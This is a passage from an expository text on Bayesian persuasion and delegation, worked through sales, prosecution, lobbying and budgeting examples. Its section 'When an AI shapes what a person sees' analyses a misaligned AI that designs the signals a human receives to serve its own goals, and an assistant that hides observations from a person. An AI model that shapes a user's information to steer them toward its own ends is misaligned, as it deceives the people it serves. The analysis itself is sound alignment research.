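A difference in values can be tolerable for the same reason. In another of their examples, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. The selector would leave it closed because the average is −12.5 dollars. Before deciding whether to open it, the actor learns one amount that is not in the box. The actor values each sum by the square root of its size, counting losses as negative, so −400 counts as only −20, against 5, 10 and 15 for the gains.

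Over the twelve equally likely cases, a loyal actor with the same information would open the box only after ruling out −400, and would earn the selector 29.2 dollars on average. The actual actor also opens it after ruling out 25, which is a mistake by the selector's measure and lowers her average to 22.9 dollars. Her regret is about 6.3 dollars, but delegating still beats leaving the box closed. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even for a fixed fee of 50 dollars, but the score they report for the actor leaves out the fee. After paying it, she would be about 27 dollars worse off than with the box closed. Delegating is a mistake at any fee above 22.9 dollars.

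Small differences in values can also outweigh better information. In a version with −5, 3 or 8 in the box, the selector earns 2 on average by always opening it. A loyal actor who could rule out one amount would earn her 2.33. The actor in the example overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability, and earns her 1.92. She should decide for herself, because the difference in values loses her 0.42, more than the 0.33 she gains from the information.

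Herrmann and colleagues add a third consideration, which they call reach. An actor may have options that the selector lacks. Even an actor that tried to minimise the selector's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one. Reach can also make delegation more dangerous if the additional options include much worse ones.

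## How information can harm, and how the best signal is found

In the sales example, showing the salesperson each customer's exact type raised commissions but cut the expected true utility from 6.5 to 3.2. The selector therefore has to search for the best signal structure, using either a graph of its value function W or a linear programme.

### Why information never hurts the party that acts

That finer information never lowers the actor's expected V follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. It compares two signal structures, A and B, for the same states. B is a *garbling* of A if someone who saw A's signals but not the state could produce B's signals from them, by merging some or adding noise. For instance, a clerk who saw each customer's exact type could reproduce the screen that flags only E customers by blanking out the other two types. According to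 the theorem, three statements are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every decision maker, whatever their possible actions and their utilities, expects at least as much with A as with B.
- Any behaviour that is possible with B, meaning any set of probabilities for each action in each state, is also possible with A.

If B is a garbling of A, an actor who has A can garble it privately and then act as if it had B, so A is worth at least as much as B. The theorem also establishes a converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, then B is worth more than A in some decision problem.

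Many pairs of structures have no fixed ranking, because neither is a garbling of the other. One example is learning whether a customer is E versus learning whether a customer is S. In the first customer mix, with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for E, O and S, the salesperson expects a commission of 5.6 from learning about E and 6.2 from learning about S. If the specialist plan paid 20 instead of 8 with E customers, the figures would be 8.0 and 7.7, reversing the order.

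The theorem also has a geometric explanation, which shows where the selector's position differs. At a posterior q, the highest expected proxy utility the actor can get is

V*(q) = the maximum over actions a of Σ q(ω) V(a, ω)

For a fixed action, the sum is linear in q, so with two states its graph is a straight line. At each q, V* equals the highest of these lines, so V* is convex, meaning its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. A finer signal structure splits the signal that led to q into several signals whose posteriors average to q. The average of a convex function over several points is never below its value at their average, so the finer structure cannot make the actor worse off.

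In the first mix, 0.375 of customers are S and the rest are O. With the blank screen, V* is 5, the commission on the standard plan. Full disclosure splits the group into O customers, with a V* of 5, and S customers, with a V* of 9. The average V* is then 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 9 = 6.5, a gain of 1.5 per customer.

### Why the argument fails for the selector

The actor chooses the action with the highest expected V, and W is the expected U of that action, so W is not a maximum over actions. W is linear in the posterior as long as the actor's choice stays the same, so information that doesn't change the choice has no value to the selector. W can jump where the actor switches actions, and a downward jump breaks convexity.

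Let s be the share of S customers in a group of O and S customers. W is 6 − s up to the switching point of 3/7 and −6s beyond it. Full disclosure gives 6(1 − s) − 6s on average.

| Share of S | W without further information | Average W with full disclosure | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.80 | 3.60 | −2.20 |
| 0.375 | 5.63 | 1.50 | −4.13 |
| 0.50 | −3.00 | 0 | +3.00 |
| 0.80 | −4.80 | −3.60 | +1.20 |

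The same information harms customers in the first two groups and helps them in the other two. When S customers are rare, disclosure lets the salesperson single them out for the high-fee plan. When they are common, the salesperson already sells that plan to everyone, so disclosure spares the O customers from it.

Regret accounts for all such harm. A loyal actor would get the highest expected U at each posterior, and that maximum is convex for the same reason as V*. Since W equals this maximum minus regret, a finer signal can lower the selector's result only if it raises regret by more than it raises a loyal actor's result. In the sales example, the whole fall from 6.5 to 3.2 comes from higher regret.

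*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) gives a smaller example with two equally likely states. The table multiplies all the paper's payoffs by √2 to make them whole numbers, which doesn't change any decision.

| Option | V in state 1 | V in state 2 | U in state 1 | U in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An uninformed actor expects a V of 0 from either option. Ties are conventionally broken in the selector's favour, so the actor takes f and U is 1. An informed actor takes g in state 1, which gives a U of −1, and f in state 2, which gives a U of 1. The average is 0, so full information lowers the selector's expected U from 1 to 0.

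The example depends on that tie. If the uninformed actor took g instead, the selector would expect −0.5 without information and would gain 0.5 from full disclosure. A slight change in the prior, such as giving state 1 a probability of 0.49, removes the tie. The uninformed actor then strictly prefers f, and U is 1 without information but 0.02 with full disclosure.

If state 1 has a probability of 0.6, the uninformed actor takes g and U is −0.6, while full disclosure gives −0.2. The selector can do much better by revealing state 1 in a third of the cases where it holds and sending a neutral signal otherwise. It then reveals state 1 with probability 0.2, and U is −1 in those cases. The neutral signal has a probability of 0.8 and leaves the two states equally likely, so the actor takes f and U is 1. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

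### Reading the best value off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general method for finding such signals. The selector wants the set of posteriors with the highest average W among all sets that average to the prior.

With two states, W can be plotted against the probability of one of them. If a straight line joins two points on the graph, its height at the prior is the expected U from a signal structure that produces those two posteriors. The greatest height that any such line can reach at each probability gives the *concave envelope* of W, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below W. The best attainable value is the height of the envelope at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with very similar methods, developed to analyse repeated games.

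In the example from Higashi and colleagues, W is 1 until the probability of state 1 reaches 0.5, and the negative of that probability afterwards. The envelope stays at 1 up to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to −1 at a probability of 1. At 0.6 its height is 0.6, which confirms that the neutral signal was the best choice.

For the prosecutor and judge, let q be the probability of guilt. The judge convicts if q is at least 0.5 and acquits otherwise, so W is 1 when the judge convicts and 0 when the judge acquits. The envelope is 2q for q up to 0.5 and 1 for higher q. At the prior of 0.3 the envelope is 0.6, so the prosecutor can achieve a conviction rate of at most 60 per cent.

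The graph also gives the investigation that achieves this rate. The line runs between the posteriors 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.3 only with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the probability of each result in each state:

π(s | ω) = q(ω) P(s) / p(ω)

This gives the familiar probabilities of an incriminating result, 1 for a guilty defendant and 3/7 for an innocent one. The same line covers other priors. If 10 per cent of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get 20 per cent convicted, and if 40 per cent were guilty, 80 per cent. Above 50 per cent, the judge convicts without evidence, so the prosecutor gains nothing from an investigation.

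The judge gains nothing from the investigation that is best for the prosecutor. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With the evidence from that investigation, she convicts all the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants, and correctly acquits another 40 per cent, so she is still right 70 per cent of the time. Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that the evidence won't make her decisions worse on average. Full disclosure would make all her verdicts correct.

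Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if one action is worse for the selector than all others in every state, the best signal leads to it only when the actor is certain it is right. In the prosecutor's case, for example, the judge acquits only people she knows to be innocent. If a guilty person were among them, the prosecutor could design the investigation to return an incriminating result for that person, which would add a conviction and strengthen the case against the others who get that result.

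The other feature is the actor's indifference between two actions. It arises when the selector benefits from sending signals and one of the best signals leaves every state possible, except in special cases where the selector's own preferences are exactly tied. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after an incriminating result, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent people produce one.

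Sometimes the shape of W is enough to identify the best signal without a search. Silence is best if W is concave, and full disclosure is best if W is convex. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a lobbyist (the selector) decides how informative a study to fund, and a politician (the actor) then sets a policy between 0 and 1. The politician wants the policy to match ω, the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist wants it to match αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the lobbyist's ideal responds to ω. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal.

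The politician sets the policy equal to m, the average of ω at her posterior. Expanding the lobbyist's squared loss gives

W = (2α − 1) m² + terms with the same average under every signal structure

More information spreads out the values of m, which raises the average of m². Full disclosure is therefore best for the lobbyist if α is above 1/2, and silence is best if α is below 1/2. For example, if ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1, full disclosure raises the average of m² from 0.25 to 0.5. The lobbyist gains 0.125 when α is 0.75 and loses 0.125 when α is 0.25.

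The value of ω*, however extreme, does not affect the decision, because it makes the lobbyist worse off by the same amount on average under every study. A large disagreement is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold information. The decision here depends on whether the lobbyist wants the policy to respond to the facts about as much as the politician does.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test for whether any signal would serve the selector better than none. When there are finitely many actions, the selector benefits from some signal if the actor strictly prefers its default action at the prior and there is some news that the selector, on learning it privately, would rather share than let the actor take the default action. The selector can then share this news rarely enough that the actor still takes the default action the rest of the time.

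Bringing the actor's preferences closer to the selector's cannot lower the best attainable value. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's definition, preferences become closer if, at every posterior, the selector rates the actor's new choice at least as highly as its old one. W then does not fall at any posterior, and neither does its envelope. The best signal may still become less informative. A more sympathetic actor makes better use of information, which favours disclosure, but it also needs less persuasion.

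### The same problem as a linear programme

W cannot be drawn when there are more than three states, but the selector can find the same best value by linear programming, which maximises a linear sum subject to linear constraints. Bergemann and Morris stress that an information designer cannot force anyone to act in a particular way. The obedience constraints include this limit in the programme.

Let x(a, ω) be the probability that the state is ω and the selector recommends action a. The programme is to maximise

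Σ x(a, ω) U(a, ω), summed over all actions and states

subject to three sets of constraints:

- x(a, ω) ≥ 0 for every action and state
- Σ x(a, ω) = p(ω) for every state, summing over actions
- Σ x(a, ω) [V(a, ω) − V(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action a and alternative b, summing over states

The last line is the obedience constraint. If we divide it by the total probability of recommending a, it becomes a comparison of expected V at the posterior, but leaving out the division keeps it linear. With three plans and three customer types, there are nine unknowns, three equations for the prior and six obedience constraints.

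Now suppose the shares of E, O and S customers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The payoffs are the same as before, but the screen that worked best in the first mix now performs very badly.

| What the salesperson learns | Plans sold to E, O, S | Expected V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | standard, standard, standard | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Whether the customer is E | specialist, high-fee, high-fee | 6.0 | −0.4 |
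| Whether the customer is S | standard, standard, high-fee | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Whether the customer is O | high-fee, standard, high-fee | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| The exact type | specialist, standard, high-fee | 7.2 | 2.0 |

If every customer got the plan with the highest U, the result would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.4. The office cannot achieve this. It would have to identify every E customer, but then half of the remaining customers would be S, and the salesperson would sell all of those remaining customers the high-fee plan.

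The best solution keeps some E customers in that group. Compared with the high-fee plan, the standard plan pays 4 more with an E customer, 3 more with an O customer and 4 less with an S customer. Let m be the share of all customers who are E and remain behind the blank screen together with every O and S customer. The salesperson accepts the standard plan for the group if

4m + 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.4 ≥ 0, so m ≥ 0.1

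Half of the E customers must therefore stay hidden. The office flags the other half, chosen at random, and leaves the screen blank for everyone else. Flagged customers are 0.1 of the total and get the specialist plan. The expected U is

0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.9

The hidden E customers protect the S customers by lowering the salesperson's expected payoff from selling the high-fee plan. Each hidden E customer gives up 5, the difference between the specialist and standard plans, and offsets the salesperson's temptation to sell the high-fee plan to one S customer, who would lose 11 by getting it.

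The office could instead flag every E customer and make the blank screen safe by identifying some S customers. It would have to identify a quarter of the S customers, or 0.1 of all customers, to reduce the share of S among customers with a blank screen to 3/7. The identified S customers would get the high-fee plan, and the expected U would be 5.3, lower than with no signal.

No scheme that the salesperson would obey can score above 5.9. We can prove this by adding 1.25 to the selector's score for each unit by which the standard plan out-earns the high-fee plan among customers recommended the standard plan. Because the salesperson obeys, those units total zero or more, so the addition cannot lower the score. With the addition, an E customer contributes at most 10, either from the specialist plan or from the standard plan (5 + 1.25 × 4). An O customer contributes at most 6 + 1.25 × 3 = 9.75,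 and an S customer at most 5 − 1.25 × 4 = 0. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.9.

When the screen is blank, both plans pay an average commission of exactly 5, so the figure of 5.9 holds only if the salesperson breaks the tie in favour of the standard plan. If the salesperson chose the high-fee plan instead, the expected U would be −1.4. The next table shows the result for other proportions of flagged E customers.

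| Share of E customers flagged | Plan sold at the blank screen | Expected U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | standard | 5.40 |
| 25% | standard | 5.65 |
| 40% | standard | 5.80 |
| 50% | standard, by the tie rule | 5.90 |
| 51% | high-fee | −1.38 |
| 100% | high-fee | −0.40 |

The tie rule is a harmless mathematical convention, since the office can get as close to 5.9 as it likes while the salesperson strictly prefers the standard plan. In practice the office would want a margin in case its figures for commissions or customer shares are slightly wrong. Flagging 40 per cent of E customers lowers expected U by only 0.1 and gives the standard plan a lead of about 0.09 in average commission.

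With still more S customers, the office can no longer protect all of them. Suppose the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Even if all E customers stay hidden, they and the O customers can offset an S share of only (4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.425. The office does best to flag no E customers and to identify the remaining 0.075, or 15 per cent of S customers, as easily misled. It knowingly exposes these customers to the high-fee plan so that everyone else gets the standard plan. The expected U is about 4.5, compared with −3 for no signal and 0.8 for full disclosure.

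### When an AI shapes what a person sees

An AI system that advises people or summarises information for them controls what they see before they act, so the AI is the selector and the human is the actor. If the AI is misaligned, the labels can mislead, because U stands for what the AI pursues and V for the human's own interest.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much useful information reaches a person in this position. The state of the world is a string of n bits. The human guesses every bit and scores 1 for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and scores 1 for each bit the human guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. It commits to a signal structure that the human knows. With a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, this is the same as the prosecutor and judge problem.

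Let R₀ be the number of bits the human expects to get right from the prior alone. The main theorem limits the human's expected score when the AI uses a structure that is best for itself. Even if the AI picks the one most helpful to the human among several equally good for itself, the score is at most

(n + R₀) / 2

So the AI can supply at most half of the accuracy the human lacks. Guessing the more likely value of each bit gets at least half of them right, so R₀ is at least n/2 and the limit is at most 3/2 of R₀.

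The proof has two main parts:

1. For any bit, the human's score plus the AI's score is at most 1 plus the value of the bit. The expected total for the two parties therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of 1s in the string. Whatever the AI gains beyond a certain point reduces what the human can get.
2. The AI can always secure a good score with a simple trick. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows both strings without identifying the real one. Wherever either string has a 1, the human gives a 1 a probability of at least 1/2 and guesses 1, with ties going to the AI. A bit that is 1 with probability p leads to a guess of 1 with probability 2p − p².

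An AI that uses its best structure does at least as well as it would with this trick, which limits how much the human can get. If every bit has p = 0.3, the AI gets 0.51 per bit from the trick, so the human gets at most 1.3 − 0.51 = 0.79 per bit. The general limit for this case is 0.85. Without any signal, the human would get 0.7.

The 3/2 figure is an upper bound on the human's benefit, even though the paper's title uses the word "guarantees". The only lower bound comes from Blackwell's result that a human who understands the signal structure does no worse than R₀. When the bits are independent, the human gets only R₀, because the AI can treat each bit as the prosecutor treats a defendant. Yachbes and Tardos show that a small departure from independence allows only a small gain. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits, the human gains at most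 ηn correct guesses, which is five for 100 bits and η = 0.05.

Correlated bits can leave the human better off, because a signal that misleads about one bit may reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the human's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The maximum ratio therefore lies between 1.26 and 1.5, and they leave its exact value open. The gain in this example also depends on the AI's goodwill. Five of the six bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if the AI stays silent, the tie rule gives it five guesses of 1, which is its best possible score. It therefore has no reason of its own to choose the helpful signal over silence.

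An AI with exactly the same goals as the human may also hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant and a human who share the same reward. Each may see only part of the world, and only the human knows her preferences. An action by the assistant *interferes* with observation if another action has the same effects on the world and the reward but gives the human a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense.

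If the human observes everything the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant tries to install a software package, which works half the time, and can turn on a log that shows whether it worked. The human can then run an experiment that earns 1 if the package is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without the log, she expects −0.5 from the experiment and does not run it. With the log, she runs it only after a success, so her expected payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, even though this reveals when the installation fails.

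Private knowledge gives the assistant a reason to hide things. In another example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of a program so she can install one. Some versions are incompatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best assistant removes the incompatible ones, so every version she sees will work. If one of four versions were compatible, a random choice from the full list would succeed a quarter of the time, while any choice from the shortened list would succeed.

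A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though the removal looks like a loss of information when considered without that rule. Comparing whole policies instead of single actions, Emmons and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies for human and assistant never involves interference. The proof extends Blackwell's reasoning. If a less informative policy is part of a best pair, the assistant can switch to the more informative one, and the human can add the noise herself. The prosecutor's judge would not cooperate in this way, because she does not share the prosecutor's aims.

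A best pair without interfering actions also exists when the assistant has a free channel for sending messages to the human. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. If she picks her favourite each time, the assistant learns nothing from her first choice about which machine she would want later. It can learn her preference by making one of the first two machines appear to have graphics chips. This is interference even at the level of whole policies, and the assistant still has a reason to do it when it can send messages to the human. If she can also send messages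 to the assistant, she can state her preference, which removes that reason.

Emmons and colleagues simulate the trade-off with five products. Each product has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide products from the human, who then chooses by the attribute she sees. In 30,000 simulated trials per setting, when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a limit.

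The expected values can be calculated exactly for a human who never makes errors and an assistant who sees the second attribute of all five products. The assistant hides the products with the lowest second attribute.

| Products hidden | Expected value of the human's choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

Hiding four products makes the choice for the human and wastes everything she knows, while hiding none wastes everything the assistant knows.

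Even a fully aligned assistant with no private knowledge has a reason to withhold detail from a human who makes mistakes. Blackwell's theorem assumes an actor who always takes the best action. Emmons and colleagues consider a human who errs more often when the options are close in value, choosing each with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value. Suppose she must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting without giving its value, so she expects it to be worth 4 and picks it 98 per cent of the time. A full manual also gives the value. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she picks the wrong one 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her expected result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the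 manual.

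## Choosing signals compared with limiting actions

The head office could tell the salesperson each customer's exact type and forbid the high-fee plan, instead of hiding information. In this approach, called delegation, the actor learns the state and the selector fixes in advance which actions the actor may take. Hiding information and limiting actions involve the same trade-off, since more information or more freedom lets the actor respond better to the facts but gives the selector less control over the actor's bias.

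### The best cap for a biased actor

In the standard example of Holmström's delegation problem, the state θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the action y is also a number. The selector loses (y − θ)² and the actor loses (y − θ − b)², where b is between 0 and 1/2. For example, the actor could be a department head who knows that a project needs θ but always wants to spend b more. If the selector doesn't limit the actor's choice, the actor chooses θ + b, and the selector loses b² in every state.

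Suppose the selector imposes a cap, c. The actor still chooses θ + b in states below c − b and chooses c in all higher states. The selector's expected loss is

b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

where the integral runs from c − b to 1. Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative for caps below 1 − b and positive above, so the best cap is 1 − b. It binds in states from 1 − 2b to 1. The average of those states is 1 − b, so the cap is the right action on average wherever it binds. With b = 0.2, for example, the best cap is 0.8, and it lowers the expected loss from 0.04 to about 0.029.

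The selector gains nothing by also forbidding a range of actions in the middle. An actor who wanted an action in a gap of width g would move to the nearer edge. Upward and downward moves balance, so the actor still exceeds θ by b on average, but the variance of the moves adds g²/12 to the selector's average loss in those states. A binding floor would raise actions that are already too high. The best permitted set is therefore an interval with a cap.

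*Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation* (Lou, 2021) credits the exact solution for this case to Melumad and Shibano (1991), who also found cases in which the best permitted set consists of two separate intervals. If the selector's ideal action rises by r for every unit that the actor's rises, a gap of width g between the intervals changes the average loss by g²(2 − r)/12, so the gap reduces the loss when r is greater than 2. In an extreme example from Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, the actor wants to match the state, while the selector wants action 0 in states below 1/2 and action 1 in states above. Permitting only those two actions makes the actor choose exactly as the selector wants.

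Signals alone cannot correct a constant bias, because the actor chooses its average estimate of the state plus b whatever it learns. The selector's expected loss is b² plus the variance the signal leaves unresolved, so full disclosure is the best signal and the loss is b². A cap on the action gives a lower loss for every b up to 1/2.

### The salesperson under a ban

In the sales example, which approach works better depends on the mix of customers. In the second mix, where the best possible signal gave an expected U of 5.9, the office can do better by banning the high-fee plan and disclosing every customer's type. E customers then get the specialist plan and everyone else gets the standard plan. These are the best plans for their types, so the expected U reaches its maximum of 6.4.

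The ban has no downside here because the high-fee plan is never right for anyone. We can add a fourth type, H, for customers who need that plan. With an H customer, the specialist, standard and high-fee plans pay commissions of 1, 5 and 9 and are worth 0, 2 and 10 to the customer. The commissions are the same as with S customers, so the salesperson has no reason to treat the two types differently, even though the high-fee plan harms S customers and helps H customers.

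Let the shares of E, O, S and H be 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Under full disclosure, both S and H customers get the high-fee plan, and the expected U is

0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

The ban moves both types to the standard plan. S customers gain 11 each and H customers lose 8 each, which raises the expected U to 5.8.

A signal can avoid both losses. The office reveals E and H customers and leaves the screen blank for O and S. One third of the customers behind the blank screen are S, so the high-fee plan would pay 2 × 2/3 + 9 × 1/3 = 4.33 on average against 5 for the standard plan. The salesperson sells them the standard plan, and the expected U is

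0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.4

Again every customer gets the best plan, so no arrangement could do better.

The next table compares the remedies in these mixes and in a fourth with more S customers and fewer O customers to hide them among.

| Shares of E, O, S, H | Full disclosure | Ban with full disclosure | Best signal without a ban | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
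| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.65 | 7.2 |

Banning an action works when the action is never right. When it is right in some cases, a signal works if the selector can pool the harmful cases with others in which the actor would choose something else. Neither condition holds in the fourth mix, and both remedies fall well short. The best signal for that mix has to hide every E customer and still exposes an eighth of the S customers to the high-fee plan.

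The rule for bans needs a qualification, because a ban moves the actor to its second choice, which may also be bad. If the specialist plan paid 6 instead of 1 with S customers, banning the high-fee plan would lead the salesperson to sell those customers the specialist plan, which is worth −1 to them.

To enforce a ban, the office needs to see which plans are sold, but it doesn't need to know the customer shares or control what the salesperson knows. A signal requires control over that information, but no one has to check the sales afterwards. In the first mix, if the salesperson can recognise S customers unaided, no signal can give more than 3.2, while the ban still gives 6.5.

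An office that can do both could permit the high-fee plan only for customers with an H flag. This would achieve the highest possible figure in all four mixes. But the permitted set would then depend on the customer, so the office would have to check each sale against the customer's file.

### An equivalence between the two problems

The remedies are closely related mathematically, though they can give very different results for the same salesperson. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of delegation problems can be translated into persuasion problems and back, so solving one solves the other. In their basic model, states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and every state is equally likely. The actor's preferred action rises with the state, and its payoff falls as the action moves away from it.

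In both problems, the selector chooses a set of points between 0 and 1 that must include both endpoints. In the delegation problem, these points are the permitted actions. In the persuasion problem, they are the boundaries of the intervals the signal reports. If the set includes a whole stretch of points, the signal reveals the exact state within that stretch.

The translation swaps the roles of states and actions. Suppose a slight increase in the action is worth k per unit to one party in the delegation problem when the state is θ and the action is x. In the matching persuasion problem, a slight increase in the action must be worth −k per unit to the same party when the state is x and the action is θ. If this holds for both parties at every pair of values, every set of points gives each party the same expected payoff in the two problems, apart from a constant.

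The capped department head illustrates the translation. If b = 0.2 and the range of actions is extended to run from 0 to 3, the compulsory top action is too high for the actor to choose. The best permitted set contains every action up to 0.8, plus the unused action 3. In the matching persuasion problem, the state runs from 0 to 3 and the actions from 0 to 1. The selector wants the action to match the state, while the actor wants it to be 0.2 lower. The best signal reveals the exact state if it is at most 0.8 and pools all higher states.

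The cap in one problem and the point where pooling begins in the other are both 0.8. Pooling makes the actor choose 1 in every state above 0.8. With full disclosure, the actor would still choose 1 in states above 1.2, but between 0.8 and 1.2 it would choose the state minus 0.2, which is further from what the selector wants.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's proof uses a third problem, in which an actor can choose one test from a menu before deciding whether to act. Each test reveals whether the state is above or below a cutoff. Choosing a test is like choosing a permitted action. The cutoffs on the menu divide the states into intervals, and an actor who learned which interval contains the state would make the same decision as one who chose the most useful test.

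The equivalence is between two matching problems with different payoffs. With the same payoffs, the remedies lead to different behaviour, so a given selector can't simply swap one for the other. Suppose the actor wants to match a state between 0 and 1. If a signal reveals whether the state is above 1/3, the actor chooses 1/6 below that point and 2/3 above it. If the selector instead reveals the state and permits only the actions 1/6 and 2/3, the actor switches at 5/12, halfway between them. To get these two actions, the selector must therefore use the signal if the switch should be at 1/3 and the permitted set if it should be at 5/12.

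The 2025 *Econometrica* version extends the result to arrangements that involve chance. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that the two problems are equivalent for all such arrangements in which higher states lead to higher actions. If the marginal payoffs are linear, the equivalence holds without that restriction.

### Limiting actions and information together

Lou studies a selector who can restrict both information and actions. The selector fixes a permitted set of actions and a signal structure in advance, and only the actor sees the signal. This could describe senior managers who control access to data but have no time to analyse it.

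In Lou's model the actor always wants a higher action than the selector does. Under two conditions on how the two parties' costs rise with the action, the best combination has three properties:

- The permitted set contains finitely many actions.
- The signal reports only which of several intervals contains the state.
- After every signal, the actor takes the permitted action that the selector would also have chosen on the same information.

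The third property means that the actor has no regret relative to the permitted actions, even though the two parties disagree about the ideal action. If they disagreed about which permitted action to take after some signal, the selector could do better by merging that signal with a neighbouring one and replacing the two recommended actions with one more moderate action. The actor would respond less precisely to the state, but the selector would gain more from the lower action than it lost from the reduced precision.

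The uniform, quadratic case meets Lou's conditions. With a large bias of b = 0.45, the best combination reveals only whether the state is in the lower or upper half of its range, and permits only the actions 0.45 and 0.95. After the lower signal, the average state is 0.25 and the actor's ideal action is 0.70, exactly midway between the permitted ones. By the tie rule it takes 0.45, which the selector also prefers. After the upper signal, the average state is 0.75 and the actor's ideal action is 1.20, so it takes 0.95. This is also the permitted action closer to the selector's ideal of 0.75.

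| Arrangement with b = 0.45 | Selector's expected loss | Actor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, no limits | 0.203 | 0 |
| Selector fixes the action at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.286 |
| Full disclosure, cap at 0.55 | 0.081 | 0.243 |
| Two signals, two permitted actions | 0.061 | 0.083 |

The cap is barely better for the selector than fixing the action herself, because it has to be very tight when the actor is this biased. Coarse information lets her permit an action as high as 0.95 without the actor taking it in the lower half. The actor also prefers coarse information with the higher action available to full information with the cap.

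Controlling information adds little when the bias is small, since the actor then behaves almost as the selector wants. It adds nothing once b reaches 1/2, at which point the selector does best by fixing the action. Lou also proves that the selector permits more actions and does better when the actor is less biased, a result that extends beyond the uniform case. A selector may therefore want to reduce the bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) studies this option alongside signals, and gives training, screening and internal controls as examples of ways to reduce bias.

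Combining the two remedies can also change the form of the best regulation. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk analyse a regulator who limits the prices of a monopolist that knows its own costs. With linear demand and costs that cluster around a single peak, the best rule is a price cap, which must be higher if the monopolist can leave the market. In Lou's version, the monopolist has private information about its customers instead, and the regulator can also limit how it uses their data. The best policy is then a short list of permitted prices, with customers grouped into a few broad segments.

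### Choosing the inputs of an algorithm

A regulator may be able to restrict the data an algorithm uses but not choose the algorithm itself. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of choosing signals. The regulator is the selector, and the actor is the organisation that sets the algorithm, such as a bank or a hospital. The algorithm makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. The organisation wants to minimise a weighted sum of the average errors in two groups. The regulator also wants to reduce both average errors, as well as the gap between them, and regulators may weigh these aims differently.

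The regulator can remove an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. For instance, Liang and colleagues mention that in 1997 administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the law school's admissions committee ranges instead of applicants' exact test scores.

With only two possible decisions, the obedience constraints reduce to one condition, that the organisation does at least as well as it would with no information. The regulator can achieve any pair of group errors that meets this condition and that some algorithm could produce from the original inputs. Following the recommendations differs from always deciding no only for people with a recommendation of yes, so if following is at least as good overall, the organisation is willing to obey a yes. The same reasoning applies to a no, with always deciding yes as the comparison.

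This argument fails because the salesperson has three plans. In the second customer mix, the salesperson would earn 5.6 by selling each customer the plan that is best for them, compared with 5.0 with no information. No signal can achieve this outcome.

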